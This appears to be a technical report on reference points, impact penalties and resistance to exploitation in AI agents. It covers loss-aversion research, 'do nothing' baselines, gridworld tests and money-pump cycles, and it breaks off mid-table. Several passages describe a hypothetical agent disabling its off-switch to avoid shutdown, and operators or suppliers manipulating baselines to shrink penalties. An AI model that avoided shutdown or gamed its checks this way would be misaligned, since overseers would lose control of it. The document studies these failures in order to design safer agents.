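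In one of two experiments, 500 people chose how many rows of blurry Greek text to transcribe. They had a 50% chance of earning $0.20 a row. Otherwise they would receive a fixed payment however much they did, and that payment was probably $0 in one condition and probably $20 in the other. If the reference point is present holdings, the fixed payment shouldn't affect effort. If it is expected earnings, a loss-averse person who might well get $20 should work harder to avoid falling short of it. People chose about 26% more work when the fixed payment was likely to be $20, and the effect was larger for more loss-averse people. The theory also predicts that gain-seeking people, about 29% of the sample, would work less in that condition, but on average this group worked slightly more.

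In the other experiment, 1,024 people each received an object, such as a thermos or a picnic mat, and could exchange it for another. Some also faced a 50% chance of having to exchange it whatever they chose, which should have weakened a loss-averse person's attachment to the object. About 38% chose to exchange in both conditions. But the response depended on λ, which the researchers had estimated from earlier answers about different objects. The effect of the possible forced exchange on the share choosing to exchange was 22 percentage points higher for each additional unit of λ, and it was negative among gain-seeking people. This is hard to explain if expectations play no part. Still, the effect changed sign at a λ of about 1.5, not at 1 as the theory predicts, and the fitted model explained only about 2% of the variation in who exchanged.

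Baillon and colleagues studied which reference points people use when choosing between gambles. They gave 139 students and employees at a university in Moldova 70 choices each, and paid a third of the participants according to one of their choices, with prizes of up to a week's salary. They estimated how many people followed each of six rules for setting a reference point.

| Rule for the reference point | Estimated share of people |
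|---|---|
| Status quo (here, the participation fee) | 30% |
| The most the person can secure for certain | 30% |
| The gamble itself, as in the 2007 variant | 20% |
| The smaller of the two options' top prizes | 10% |
| The gamble's average | 6% |
| The most likely payoff | 1% |

Under the second rule, the reference is 25 for someone choosing between two gambles, where one gives an even chance of 100 or nothing and the other gives a 25% chance of 75 and otherwise 25. The other gamble guarantees at least 25. This agrees with older findings described by Bleichrodt (2006) in *Prospect Theory with Reference Points in the Opportunity Set*. People comparing a certain state of impaired health with a risky treatment counted the treatment's possible results as gains and losses from the certain state. Lim (2021), in *Ordered Reference Dependent Choice*, generalises the idea with a fixed ranking that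 picks the reference from the available options. In his model of risk, the reference is the safest option, and a safer reference makes the person more cautious about all the other options.

The Moldovan result is stronger evidence against the 2007 variant than against expectations in general. Kőszegi and Rabin meant that variant for long delays, but Baillon and colleagues applied it to quick choices. Baillon and colleagues also could not estimate the preferred personal equilibrium with their method. When they removed probability weighting from the models whose reference point depends on the gamble, the share of people using the gamble itself as their reference point fell from 20% to 10%. People probably use different reference points in different settings, so a designer who wants to predict them should test the setting in question.

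For an artificial agent, the designer can choose the rule, and each rule gives outsiders a different way to move the reference point.

| Reference point | What sets it | How fast it moves | Who can influence it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customary wealth | Past holdings | Gradually, at the rate α | Anyone who can keep holdings high or low for long enough |
| Present holdings | What the agent has now | With each trade or gift; within minutes in Knetsch's experiment | Anyone who can give the agent something or take it away |
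| Prior expectations | The agent's forecast, including its own plans | As fast as its beliefs change | Anyone who can make a credible promise, announce a price or add an option |
| The chosen option | The odds and payoffs of that option | At the moment of choice | Whoever sets or describes those odds and payoffs |
| Available options | The best guaranteed result, or the safest option | Whenever an option appears or disappears | Whoever draws up the list of options |

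### How strong is loss aversion?

The largest survey of estimates of λ, *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (published in 2024), covers 607 estimates from 150 articles and finds a mean of 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true mean lies between 1.82 and 2.10. Individual estimates vary more widely. In the 2021 version, Brown and colleagues estimate a standard deviation of about 0.74 between papers, and the middle half of the raw estimates runs from 1.34 to 2.38.

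Some critics accept loss aversion but think the usual estimate of λ is too high. Brown and colleagues discuss a 2018 reanalysis by Lukasz Walasek and others, who applied a single model to the original data behind 19 estimates and got an average of only 1.31. Others doubt that λ is a stable trait. In 2015, Walasek and Neil Stewart showed that it depends on the range of amounts in an experiment. People looked loss-averse when the possible gains were up to twice as large as the possible losses, and the pattern reversed when the losses were larger. Campos-Mercade and colleagues found that λ measured from money gambles correlated at only 0.09 with λ measured from effort, and did not predict how people responded to the change in expected pay.

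Researchers also disagree about how many people are loss-averse. About 94% of the estimates in the meta-analysis are above 1, but most of them describe groups, and a group's average can be above 1 even when many of its members are below 1. Campos-Mercade and colleagues classify about a quarter of their participants as gain-seeking, and cite work by Chapman and others that found up to 59% in the general population. Nearly half of the studies in the meta-analysis used university samples, which seem to contain fewer gain-seeking people.

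In 2018, the marketing scholars David Gal and Derek Rucker raised a more basic objection, arguing that much of the supposed evidence for loss aversion reflects inertia. Someone who likes a mug and a chocolate bar about equally has no reason to swap, whether or not losses weigh more. Kellen Mrkva and colleagues replied in 2020 that loss aversion is weaker in people with more knowledge and experience of the choice at hand, but does not disappear. The exchange experiment also gives some evidence that inertia is not the whole explanation. People with a higher estimated λ were less likely to swap in the ordinary condition but more likely to swap when they might be forced to, although the correlations were small (−0.16 and 0.10). Inertia alone would have made them hold on in both conditions.

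Anyone using λ to predict people's choices should therefore try a range of values. If someone values each unit equally apart from loss aversion, they will accept a 50–50 bet that could lose them 20 only if it could win them more than 20λ. That threshold is about 26 with the reanalysis's λ of 1.31, 39 with the meta-analytic mean and 45 with the traditional 2.25. Values of λ within one standard deviation of the mean put it between 24 and 54.

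## Choosing a "do nothing" baseline for an agent that should limit its side effects

An impact penalty charges an agent for making the world differ from a baseline, usually what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. In the form that Krakovna and colleagues use, each step is worth

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the actual state of the world, s′ is the baseline state at the same moment, and d measures the deviation between them. The weight β determines how much reward the agent will give up to avoid one unit of deviation. Suppose a robot should break eggs to make an omelette but should not break a vase to save time. If each breakage is a deviation of 1, the omelette is worth 50 and the time saved is worth 1, any weight between 1 and 50 produces this behavior.

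Let $s_t^{(k)}$ be the state at time t if the agent acts as it really did for the first k steps and then does nothing. Researchers have mainly considered three baselines:

- **Starting state:** $s'_t = s_0$, the world as it was when the agent began.
- **Inaction:** $s'_t = s_t^{(0)}$, the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing since the start.
- **Stepwise inaction:** $s'_t = s_t^{(t-1)}$, the world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action.

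Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduced the stepwise baseline in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*. They point out that each baseline fits a different assumption about why the world suits people. Someone may have arranged it before the agent started, processes already under way may be arranging it, or those processes may keep adjusting to what the agent does.

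### A vase on a conveyor belt

In one of Krakovna and colleagues' test environments, a vase on a conveyor belt will fall off the end and break unless the agent removes it. The agent gets a reward of 50 for taking the vase off, and the episode lasts 20 steps. To compare the baselines, suppose an untouched vase breaks at step 3, the deviation is 1 when the vase is broken in one state and whole in the other, and β = 4. The agent can leave the vase alone, take it off at step 1 and leave it off, or take it off at step 1 and put it back at step 2, in which case it breaks at step 5.

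| Baseline | Leaves the vase | Takes it off | Takes it off, then puts it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | −72 | 50 | −14 |
| Inaction | 0 | −22 | 42 |
| Stepwise inaction, with forecasts | 0 | 46 | 42 |

In the inaction baseline, the vase is broken from step 3 onwards. An agent that saves it receives a penalty of 4 on each of the remaining 18 steps, or 72 in total. If it then puts the vase back, it is penalized on only two steps and keeps most of the reward. Undoing a useful result to return to the baseline in this way is called offsetting.

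The starting-state baseline works well for this task because the vase was whole at the start, but it causes trouble when other people change things. Suppose the owner put the vase on the belt to scrap it, and the agent has an unrelated task worth 10. Leaving the vase alone would lower the agent's utility by 72, so the agent takes it off the belt. Stopping a change that others cause is called interference. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate it with a plate of sushi that a diner will eat when it reaches the end of the belt. An agent with this baseline has a reason to take the sushi away from the diner.

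The stepwise baseline avoids both problems, but in its simplest form it misses delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, so the agent gets no penalty. By the time the vase breaks, the baseline already includes the break. Designers can correct this with inaction rollouts, which predict what would follow from each of the two states being compared if the agent did nothing more. With these rollouts, as in the last row of the table, the agent gets a penalty of 4 for taking the vase off the belt and another 4 if it puts it back.

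Turner and colleagues show that a comparison without forecasts can greatly understate an action's effect. Suppose an agent will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps, and the penalty measures changes in its ability to earn a reward of 1 for every step it stays on. With a discount factor of 0.996, staying on forever is worth 250, and waiting one step before disabling the switch is worth 249. The penalty for disabling the switch now is therefore only 1, although the difference between staying on and shutting down is 250.

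*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives a formal test for interference. The designer removes the task reward and checks whether any policy then outscores the baseline policy. If one does, the agent has a reason to interfere. In the vase example, the starting-state penalty fails the test because doing nothing scores −72 and taking the vase off scores 0. The inaction penalty passes because doing nothing scores 0 and no policy can score higher.

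### Measuring the distance from the baseline

Most of these penalties measure deviation by what the agent can still do. The reachability of a state y from a state x is

$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi E\bigl[\gamma^{N_\pi(x;y)}\bigr]$$

where N is the number of steps the agent needs under policy π. With γ = 0.9, a state three steps away has a reachability of 0.73, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0.

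The simplest measure, unreachability, is 1 − R(s; s′), the difficulty of getting back to the baseline. It reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Relative reachability instead averages the loss of reachability over all states in the set S:

$$d_{RR}(s;s') = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{y \in S} \max\bigl(R(s';y) - R(s;y),\, 0\bigr)$$

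Attainable utility replaces the states with a set of auxiliary reward functions. It measures how much the agent could earn from each one, V, and counts increases as well as decreases:

$$d_{AU}(s;s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{R}} \bigl|V_i(s') - V_i(s)\bigr|$$

The future-tasks method rewards the agent for remaining able to do tasks that someone might want later. In a deterministic environment, the reward for each task is the smaller of the task's value from the actual state and its value from the baseline state.

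Suppose there are just four possible goals, and the agent has broken a vase and taken the diner's sushi.

| Goal | Steps from baseline | Steps from actual state | Value from baseline | Value from actual state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the window | 1 | 2 | 0.900 | 0.810 |
| Reach the desk | 2 | 2 | 0.810 | 0.810 |
| Put flowers in the vase | 3 | Impossible | 0.729 | 0 |
| Pick up the sushi | Impossible | 1 | 0 | 0.900 |

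Relative reachability counts the two losses and gives a penalty of 0.205. Attainable utility also counts the new ability to pick up the sushi and gives a penalty of 0.430. The future-tasks method gives a reward of 0.405, compared with 0.610 for an agent that stayed at the baseline. The difference is again 0.205, which illustrates Krakovna and colleagues' result that the future-tasks method and relative reachability create the same incentives when nothing is random. Without the baseline, the agent would get 0.630 for the actual state, more than the 0.610 for leaving everything alone. The baseline removes this incentive to take the sushi by removing the credit for it.

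Turner and colleagues count increases in an agent's abilities as well as decreases, because an agent that avoids shutdown keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost, and a measure that counts only decreases doesn't penalise this. But Krakovna and colleagues warn that penalising increases can also hinder changes that people want. Naiff and Goel describe another weakness, which is that an agent may get around a limit on its own abilities by building a second agent, because the measure doesn't count what the second agent can do.

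### Gridworld experiments, 2018–2020

Researchers first compared these designs in gridworlds, small simulated worlds in which an agent moves from square to square. In the revised version of their 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues tested every combination of the three baselines with unreachability, relative reachability and attainable utility. Each agent learned by trial and error over 10,000 episodes, and the researchers repeated each test 20 times.

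The results mostly matched the reasoning above. With the starting-state baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility led agents to take the sushi. Unreachability did not, but only because the moving belt made the starting state unreachable whatever the agent did, so the penalty never changed. With the inaction baseline, agents put the vase back on the belt under many versions of the penalty. The exceptions included versions that counted only irreversible losses, since taking a vase off a belt is reversible and so leaves no penalty to offset. With the stepwise baseline, agents did not put the vase back under any version.

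In another test, a box blocked the way to a goal. The agent could push it into a corner, where nobody could retrieve it, or take a slightly longer route and push it aside. With all three baselines, agents penalised for unreachability pushed the box into the corner, because both moves were irreversible and carried the same penalty. Agents using the other two measures pushed it aside.

These tests favoured the penalties in one way, because the researchers used a hidden score of what the designer really wanted to choose the weight for each version. They tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that scored best. A designer who had such a score could use it as the reward.

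Turner and colleagues changed one part of their design at a time and ran each version through five tests. The agent could push a crate into a corner, bump into a person, disable its off-switch, put a rescued vase back on a belt, or block a pallet that was already moving.

| Version | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attainable utility, stepwise baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
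| The same with a starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| The same with an inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| The same, counting only decreases | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

Five random auxiliary reward functions were enough to produce cautious behaviour. Turner and colleagues infer that an agent that stays able to pursue arbitrary goals often stays able to pursue the goal its designer intended. They also expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used the stepwise baseline and counted increases.

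In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues compared the future-tasks method with a simpler reward for being able to return to the starting state. The simpler reward failed when the task was irreversible. In a puzzle where collected coins disappeared, an agent lost this reward when it took the first coin and had no further reason to be careful with the boxes. With exact calculations, the future-tasks agent left the boxes movable. The future-tasks agent took the sushi in every episode without a baseline but never took it when a baseline was used.

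The exact method ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes. A neural network that estimated the values could handle the puzzle, but was less reliable. Agents using the network caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for agents with no penalty. With the baseline added, agents interfered with the sushi 0.05 times per episode instead of 0.64, but side effects in the other tests did not change.

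### When should an agent undo its own effects?

In a 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues argued that the stepwise baseline, which had looked like the best choice by 2019, goes too far by removing every incentive to offset. In their example, an agent has to open the front door to go to the shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. With a stepwise baseline and forecasts, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door. After that, the broken vase is part of the baseline, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. A measure that counts increases would even penalize it again for saving the vase. The inaction baseline compares the outcome with one where the door was never opened and the vase stays whole, so the agent has a reason to close the door.

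*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) distinguishes between the effects of the means and the effects of the result. People want the agent to undo actions that were only a means to completing the task, such as opening the door, but not the consequences of completing it, such as the rescued vase staying whole. None of the three baselines separates these two kinds of effects.

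One proposed solution is to keep the inaction baseline and reward the agent at every step the task stays done. In the vase example, suppose the agent gets 5 for each step the vase is off the belt, instead of a single reward of 50. Rescuing the vase and leaving it off is then worth 100 − 72 = 28, while putting it back is worth 5 − 8 = −3, so the agent no longer offsets.

Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also lead the agent to ignore other harm that comes with the finished task. Many tasks have no single finished state to reward. Finally, an agent that is still receiving reward has a reason to avoid shutdown, since each later step in the example is worth 5 − 4 = 1.

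Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal model of the task to identify the consequences of reaching the goal, and letting the agent offset all other effects. They leave open how to do this for tasks without a goal state. Naiff and Goel suggest a compromise in which the agent plans over a limited period and compares the results with what would have happened if it had done nothing since the start of that period. It would then close a door it had just opened, but would have no incentive to reverse something it did years ago that other people have since come to rely on.

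### When doing nothing does harm

All the baselines that use inaction assume that doing nothing is a sensible standard of comparison, but a car that does nothing in a bend will crash. Krakovna and colleagues note that a stepwise baseline would not penalize a self-driving car on a winding road for spilling coffee, since the crash from doing nothing would spill it anyway. Lindner and colleagues add that the ordinary inaction baseline has the same problem if the agent takes over while the car is moving.

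Suppose that 100 goals remain possible if the car steers safely without spilling the coffee, 99 if it steers safely but spills the coffee, and none if it crashes. A measure that counts only decreases gives a penalty of zero for both kinds of safe steering. A measure that also counts increases gives a penalty of 100 without the spill and 99 with it, so the agent gets a smaller penalty if it spills the coffee.

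Researchers disagree about what the baseline is for. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues wrote that it should represent what happens by default, even if that is bad, because its purpose is to filter out events that the agent did not cause. Lindner and colleagues say it should represent a safe policy. Standing still may be both the default and safe for a cleaning robot, but the default and the safe policy differ for a car. A large penalty for any deviation pushes the agent towards the baseline, so a designer who uses a large penalty needs a baseline that is safe as well as one that describes the default.

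Even with a safe baseline, designers must choose how much weight to give the penalty for side effects. In a chaotic environment, almost any action changes later events such as the weather. A high weight then stops the agent from acting at all, and a low one may let it cause serious harm. Designers often start with a high weight and lower it until the agent does its task. Lindner and colleagues warn that this can skip the useful range. If only weights between 2.1 and 2.4 work, a designer who goes from 2.5 to 2.0 moves straight from an idle agent to an unsafe one.

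Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the weight automatically for agents built on language models. Several weaker models, the overseers, score each action a that the main model is considering, as well as a baseline action a₀. The system chooses the action with the highest value of

$$U(a) - \beta_t \sum_i \bigl|q_i(a) - q_i(a_0)\bigr|$$

where U is the main model's own score and qᵢ is the score from overseer i. After each step, the system observes the harm ℓ and updates the weight:

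$$\beta_{t+1} = \beta_t + \eta\,(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

α is the rate of harm the designer will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustments. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.1, a violation with ℓ = 1 raises the weight by 0.09 and a harmless step lowers it by 0.01. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run average harm does not exceed α if the baseline action is harmless and the overseers score every other action at least slightly differently from it.

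Tests of the method used text games in which players can lie, steal or hurt people. The table gives averages for one game over 10 runs of 100 steps.

| Setting | Rate of violations | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

A separate coding experiment also stayed close to its targets. But the games have no "do nothing" action, so Overman and Bayati used the available action with the fewest violations as the baseline and counted only violations beyond that number. This made the baseline harmless by definition. If a real baseline action did harm, each harm would raise the weight and push the agent closer to the action that caused it. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that choosing a baseline can be difficult.

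Another way to define inaction is to suppose that nobody deployed the agent. Marklund and colleagues model this separately from an agent that is present and idle. In the car example, a person might then be driving. Their definition of catastrophe combines this baseline value, V∅, with the orthogonal value of a world unrelated to human preferences, V⊥. A result V is catastrophic to degree η, between 0 and 1, if

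$$V \le \eta V^{\perp} + (1 - \eta) V^{\varnothing}$$

In Marklund and colleagues' numerical example, V∅ is about 7.8 and V⊥ is 0, so a result of 3.9 or less is catastrophic to degree 0.5. About 4.1 of the 7.8 comes from the good state the world is already in, and about 3.7 from improvements that people would go on to make. If an evaluator used the world frozen at its starting state as the baseline, an agent that achieved 5 would seem to have helped, although people would have reached 7.8 without it. The no-agent baseline gives the right answer here, but it requires a forecast of what people would have done. Marklund and colleagues also measure value by the designer's preferences, but impact penalties were meant to avoid the need to specify those preferences.

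### Who decides what counts as doing nothing?

Whoever defines the default can change the penalty without changing what the agent does. The insurance scheme in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* shows how much money this can move. Its charge for an action a is

$$c(a) = \rho(L \mid a) - \rho(L \mid a_0)$$

where L is the eventual loss, ρ measures its risk, and a₀ is the default action. If the result is negative, the charge is zero. The contract sets the default as the action that commits the agent to least while serving the same intention. For example, the default for sending an email is saving a draft, and the default for paying an invoice is preparing the payment for approval.

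Suppose that paying an invoice carries a risk of 30, and the default, preparing it for approval, carries a risk of 2. The charge for paying is the difference, 28. If the operator could choose the default afterwards, they might say that the agent would otherwise have scheduled the payment for the next day, at a risk of 29. The charge for the same payment would then fall to 1.

The contract fixes the default in advance, but the charge also depends on what people assume will happen next. If they assume that a manager will approve every prepared payment without reading it, preparing a payment is almost as risky as making it, and the charge nearly disappears. In the paper, the charge is therefore well defined only once the contract also fixes the policy that follows, the measure of risk, the set of models used for forecasts, and the boundary within which actions are added together.

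The boundary matters when an operator can split an action across accounts. Suppose the total charge on an account is E²/100, where E is the total amount paid. One payment of 100 incurs a charge of 100. Ten payments of 10 from the same account also incur 100 in total, because each is charged only for what it adds to the account's total charge. But if the ten payments come from ten separate accounts, each incurs a charge of 1, for a total of 10. The paper proves that splitting an action within one boundary doesn't change the total charge, and warns that contracts need rules for combining related accounts and sessions.

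An outsider can also change what happens when the agent does nothing, without changing how "doing nothing" is defined. Suppose a supplier sets a contract to renew automatically, and the purchasing agent has an impact penalty with an inaction baseline. Renewal is now the default, so cancelling counts as a deviation. If cancelling would save the principal 20 but causes a deviation of 6 at a weight of 4, the penalty of 24 exceeds the saving and the agent lets the contract renew. If the contract had expired by default, the same penalty would have discouraged the agent from renewing it. A designer should therefore check who can change the result of inaction as well as who can define inaction.

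## Testing for sequences of trades that drain the agent

When an agent's reference point is its current holdings, it evaluates each trade from a new reference point. An outsider may therefore be able to lead it through a series of trades back to its original holdings, even if its preferences are consistent from each fixed reference point. The test is to look for a series of trades that the agent would accept one at a time and whose changes to its holdings add up to zero.

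Suppose an agent holds 10 units of each of three attributes and values each change separately. A gain of x is worth √x and a loss of x is worth −1.2√x, so λ = 1.2.

| Trade | Value to the agent | Holdings afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1, −2) | 0.30 | (11, 11, 8) |
| (+1, −2, +1) | 0.30 | (12, 9, 9) |
| (−2, +1, +1) | 0.30 | (10, 10, 10) |

Each trade is worth 1 + 1 − 1.2√2, or about 0.30, to the agent, and together the trades return it to where it started. If the agent values money in the same way, a fee of 0.06 counts as a loss of 0.29, so it will pay that fee on every trade. After a hundred rounds it has paid 18 units of money and holds the same goods as at the start. An agent whose reference stayed at (10, 10, 10) would refuse the second trade, because it would value (12, 9, 9) at −0.99.

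A tester who checks only pairs of options would miss this circle of trades. After the first trade, the agent values going straight back at −0.99, so it would refuse to and appears consistent. Apesteguia and Ballester (2007), in *A Theory of Reference-Dependent Behavior*, distinguish a condition on pairs of options from one on chains of any length. This agent meets the first and fails the second. Munro and Sugden give an example with only two goods, where the three steps of the circle are worth 2, 2 and 3 to the agent.

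The agent in the table doesn't look ahead. Suppose instead that it knows all three offers in advance, and the outsider makes each one only if the agent accepted the one before. After the first trade, the agent can foresee that it would accept the third, so accepting the second means returning to (10, 10, 10). Moving there from (11, 11, 8) is worth −0.99 to the agent, so it stops after one trade. This matters because Gustafsson counts something as a money-pump argument only if the agent knows in advance what decisions it will face. Munro and Sugden assume that traders do not foresee how their own preferences will shift, and cite an experiment in which people failed to predict such shifts.

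For an agent already in use, a tester may have only a record of what it bought and at what prices. Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2026), in *Revealed preference with optimal transport*, show how to calculate the most an outsider could have taken from the agent. In their example, a consumer buys 1 unit of one good and 2 of another when the prices are 1 and 2, then buys 2 and 1 when the prices are 2 and 1. Each purchase costs 5, but either bundle would have cost 4 in the other period. In each period, an outsider could sell the consumer the chosen bundle for 5 and buy the other one for 4, making 2 in total and ending with no change in stock. The consumer could have saved the same 2 by swapping the order of the purchases. This measure is also positive for some behaviour that involves no cycle in preferences, so a positive figure is a reason to look more closely at the trades behind it.

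### How diminishing sensitivity and loss aversion affect the circle

Each trade in the table gives the agent two small gains and one larger loss. Because of diminishing sensitivity, the agent values two gains of 1 more than one gain of 2, and one loss of 2 hurts it less than two losses of 1. Loss aversion makes the trades less attractive by multiplying losses by a weight λ. With three attributes and a square-root value function, each trade is worth 2 − λ√2 to the agent, which falls to zero when λ reaches about 1.41.

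The same pattern works with any number of attributes n. Each trade adds 1 to all but one attribute and takes n − 1 from the remaining one. If α is the exponent, the trade is worth

$$(n-1) - \lambda\,(n-1)^{\alpha}$$

which is positive only if

$$n - 1 > \lambda^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

| Exponent α | λ | Fewest attributes for a circle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 7 |
| 0.88 | 1.31 | 11 |
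| 0.88 | 1.955 | 268 |
| 0.88 | 2.25 | 862 |
| 1 | Any value above 1 | No circle |

With the standard prospect theory values, an exponent of 0.88 and a λ of 2.25, the pattern requires more than about 860 attributes, so it is unlikely to affect a human shopper. But the threshold is very sensitive to λ. With the same exponent and the λ of 1.31 from the reanalysis described earlier, 11 attributes are enough.

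The limit also applies to the number of trades. Over a full circle of trades, an attribute can add to the agent's total only if the agent gains it in more than $\lambda^{1/(1-\alpha)}$ separate steps. If every attribute has the standard α and λ, a circle therefore needs at least 862 trades, however many attributes there are. A person would tire long before that, but two programs trading with each other might not.

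A designer can rule out cycles of trades by removing diminishing sensitivity for losses. Munro and Sugden note that an agent can't cycle if its value functions are strictly concave throughout, meaning each further unit of gain is worth less and each further unit of loss hurts more.

### Conditions that rule out circles

Munro and Sugden build their own theory around a no-cycles condition. If an agent moves from bundle x to bundle y through a series of trades, accepting each one given its holdings at the time, then once it holds y it must not strictly prefer x. An agent that meets this condition cannot be money-pumped. Munro and Sugden also prove that if the available trades stay the same and such an agent keeps taking a reasonable share of the gains it sees, its holdings approach bundles that it does not want to trade away.

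Those bundles may still be poor ones. The glove trader from the start of the report can meet the no-cycles condition and still swap away every left glove, because it never returns to its starting point. Munro and Sugden offer a family of utility functions that depend on both the bundle x and the reference r:

$$u(x, r) = A(r)\Bigl[\sum_i \gamma_i\, r_i^{\,\rho-\beta}\, x_i^{\,\beta}\Bigr]^{1/\beta}, \qquad 1 > \rho \ge \beta$$

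The γs are the weights of the goods, and A(r) only rescales the result. Take ρ = −1 and β = −2, and give right gloves 1.2 times the weight of left ones. The agent then prefers whichever bundle has the lower value of

$$\frac{r_L}{x_L^2} + 1.2\,\frac{r_R}{x_R^2}$$

This agent starts with 100 left gloves and 100 right gloves. It swaps a left glove for a right one four times and refuses the fifth swap, because left gloves have become scarce enough to matter. It ends with 96 complete pairs, while the original trader ends with none. This agent's preferences still depend on its reference point, and it still cannot be led through a cycle of trades.

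Sagi's *Anchored preference relations* (2006) proposes a stricter condition, meant to exclude agents that choose something, adopt it as their new reference and then regret the choice. As Apesteguia and Ballester state it, an agent that holds y and would move to x must also rank x above y from every other reference. This rules out circles of trades, because every comparison in a circle would have to hold from a single fixed reference, and preferences from a fixed reference are consistent.

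Sagi finds that surprisingly many models fail, including cumulative prospect theory (the 1992 version described earlier) and any theory in which the agent always wants a little more of something and its indifference curves are smooth from every reference. The repaired glove trader has smooth curves and also fails. It willingly makes its fourth swap, from 97 left and 103 right gloves to 96 and 104, but from a reference of 150 left and 50 right it would rank the bundle it gave up higher. It can come to regret a trade, although nobody can pump it for money. A designer who cares only about exploitation can therefore require only the no-cycles condition.

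Sagi also shows that an agent can pass this test even if its preferences really depend on the reference point. For example, an agent could score options on several fixed scales and value each option by its smallest improvement over the reference point on any scale. It would trade y for x only if x is better on every scale, and then it would prefer x to y from any reference point.

### A starting point that only limits what the agent considers

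In *A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments* (2013), Masatlioglu and Ok use a single, fixed utility function U. The agent's endowment, which is what it already has, affects only which alternatives it will consider. The agent picks the one with the highest U from those alternatives. In one version of the model, the agent considers an alternative only if it beats the endowment on each of several criteria.

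Suppose a purchasing agent scores supply contracts on reliability and savings, and U is the sum of the two scores.

| Contract | Reliability | Savings | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Current | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Balanced | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| Reliable | 9 | 3 | 12 |

With no endowment, the agent picks the reliable contract. If it holds the current contract, it won't consider the reliable one, which saves less, so it picks the balanced one and keeps it. The agent cannot trade in a cycle because it never moves to a contract with a lower U.

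An outsider can still influence the result by changing the agent's starting point. If the agent starts with the poor contract, both of the better ones beat it on every criterion, so the agent picks the reliable contract. The supplier of the reliable contract would like the agent to start there. Masatlioglu and Ok intend very bad starting points to have no effect on the choice in this way. In their example, someone who will be homeless without a job chooses between offers in Boston and San Diego as if there were no starting point.

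Apesteguia and Ballester examined an earlier version of the model, from 2005, and found the same weakness, that whoever controls the reference point can steer the final choice. They also showed that requiring the final choice not to depend on where the agent starts removes this weakness, but reduces the model to maximising U, so the reference point has no effect.

The criteria also need to be chosen carefully. If spending less money is itself a criterion, the agent will never pay for anything, because every purchase makes it worse off on that criterion.

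### Agents that cannot rank their options

An agent may also be reluctant to trade because its preferences are incomplete, meaning that for some pairs of options it neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Thornley gives the example of choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone indifferent between the two would take the egg if it came with an extra dollar, but someone who cannot rank them may still have no preference after the dollar is added.

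The economist Michael Mandler uses fixed but incomplete preferences to explain why people keep what they have. In *Status quo maintenance reconsidered* (2004), he objects to theories in which preferences change whenever a person's endowment does, because they treat one person as a set of separate agents and leave no way to tell whether a decision made that person better off. Fixed preferences avoid this problem. In *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice* (2005), he argues that keeping the status quo also protects people with incomplete preferences from exploitation.

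A person who swaps freely between options they cannot rank might trade the egg for the album, then the album for the egg minus a dollar, and so lose a dollar. A person who trades only for something they strictly prefer keeps the egg. Their choices look inconsistent, because they won't trade the egg for the album or the album for the egg plus a dollar, yet they will trade the egg for the egg plus a dollar. But no series of such trades can leave them with something they like less than what they had.

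More recent work extends the idea. *Choices without preferences* (2025) uses incomplete preferences to explain the sunk cost effect as well as attachment to the status quo. Handfield's *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness* treats keeping the status quo as a reasonable rule of thumb for options whose values cannot be compared.

Many writers on AI safety had claimed that an agent must maximise expected utility or be open to exploitation. John Wentworth disagreed in *Why Subagents?* (2019), describing an agent that acts like a committee whose members must all approve any change. If one member prefers pepperoni on the pizza and another prefers mushrooms, the committee keeps whichever it has, so no sequence of trades can drain it.

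Thornley examined the theorems usually cited for the claim and found that none establishes it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern, for instance, assume complete preferences and prove nothing about exploitation. Thornley also proposed that an agent never choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down, which is a looser rule than always keeping the status quo. An agent that has given up A for B then refuses A−, which is worse than A. He shows that the rule never forces an agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming and it can reason backwards from them. Knowing the trades in advance is a strong assumption. If the agent gives up A for B and then unexpectedly loses B, every remaining option may be worse than A, and it cannot follow the rule.

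### Losing money and missing gains

Wentworth later changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he accepts that the committee never loses what it already has, but argues that it passes up gains. Two people share a pizza, and each can veto a change. These are their utilities for three toppings:

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
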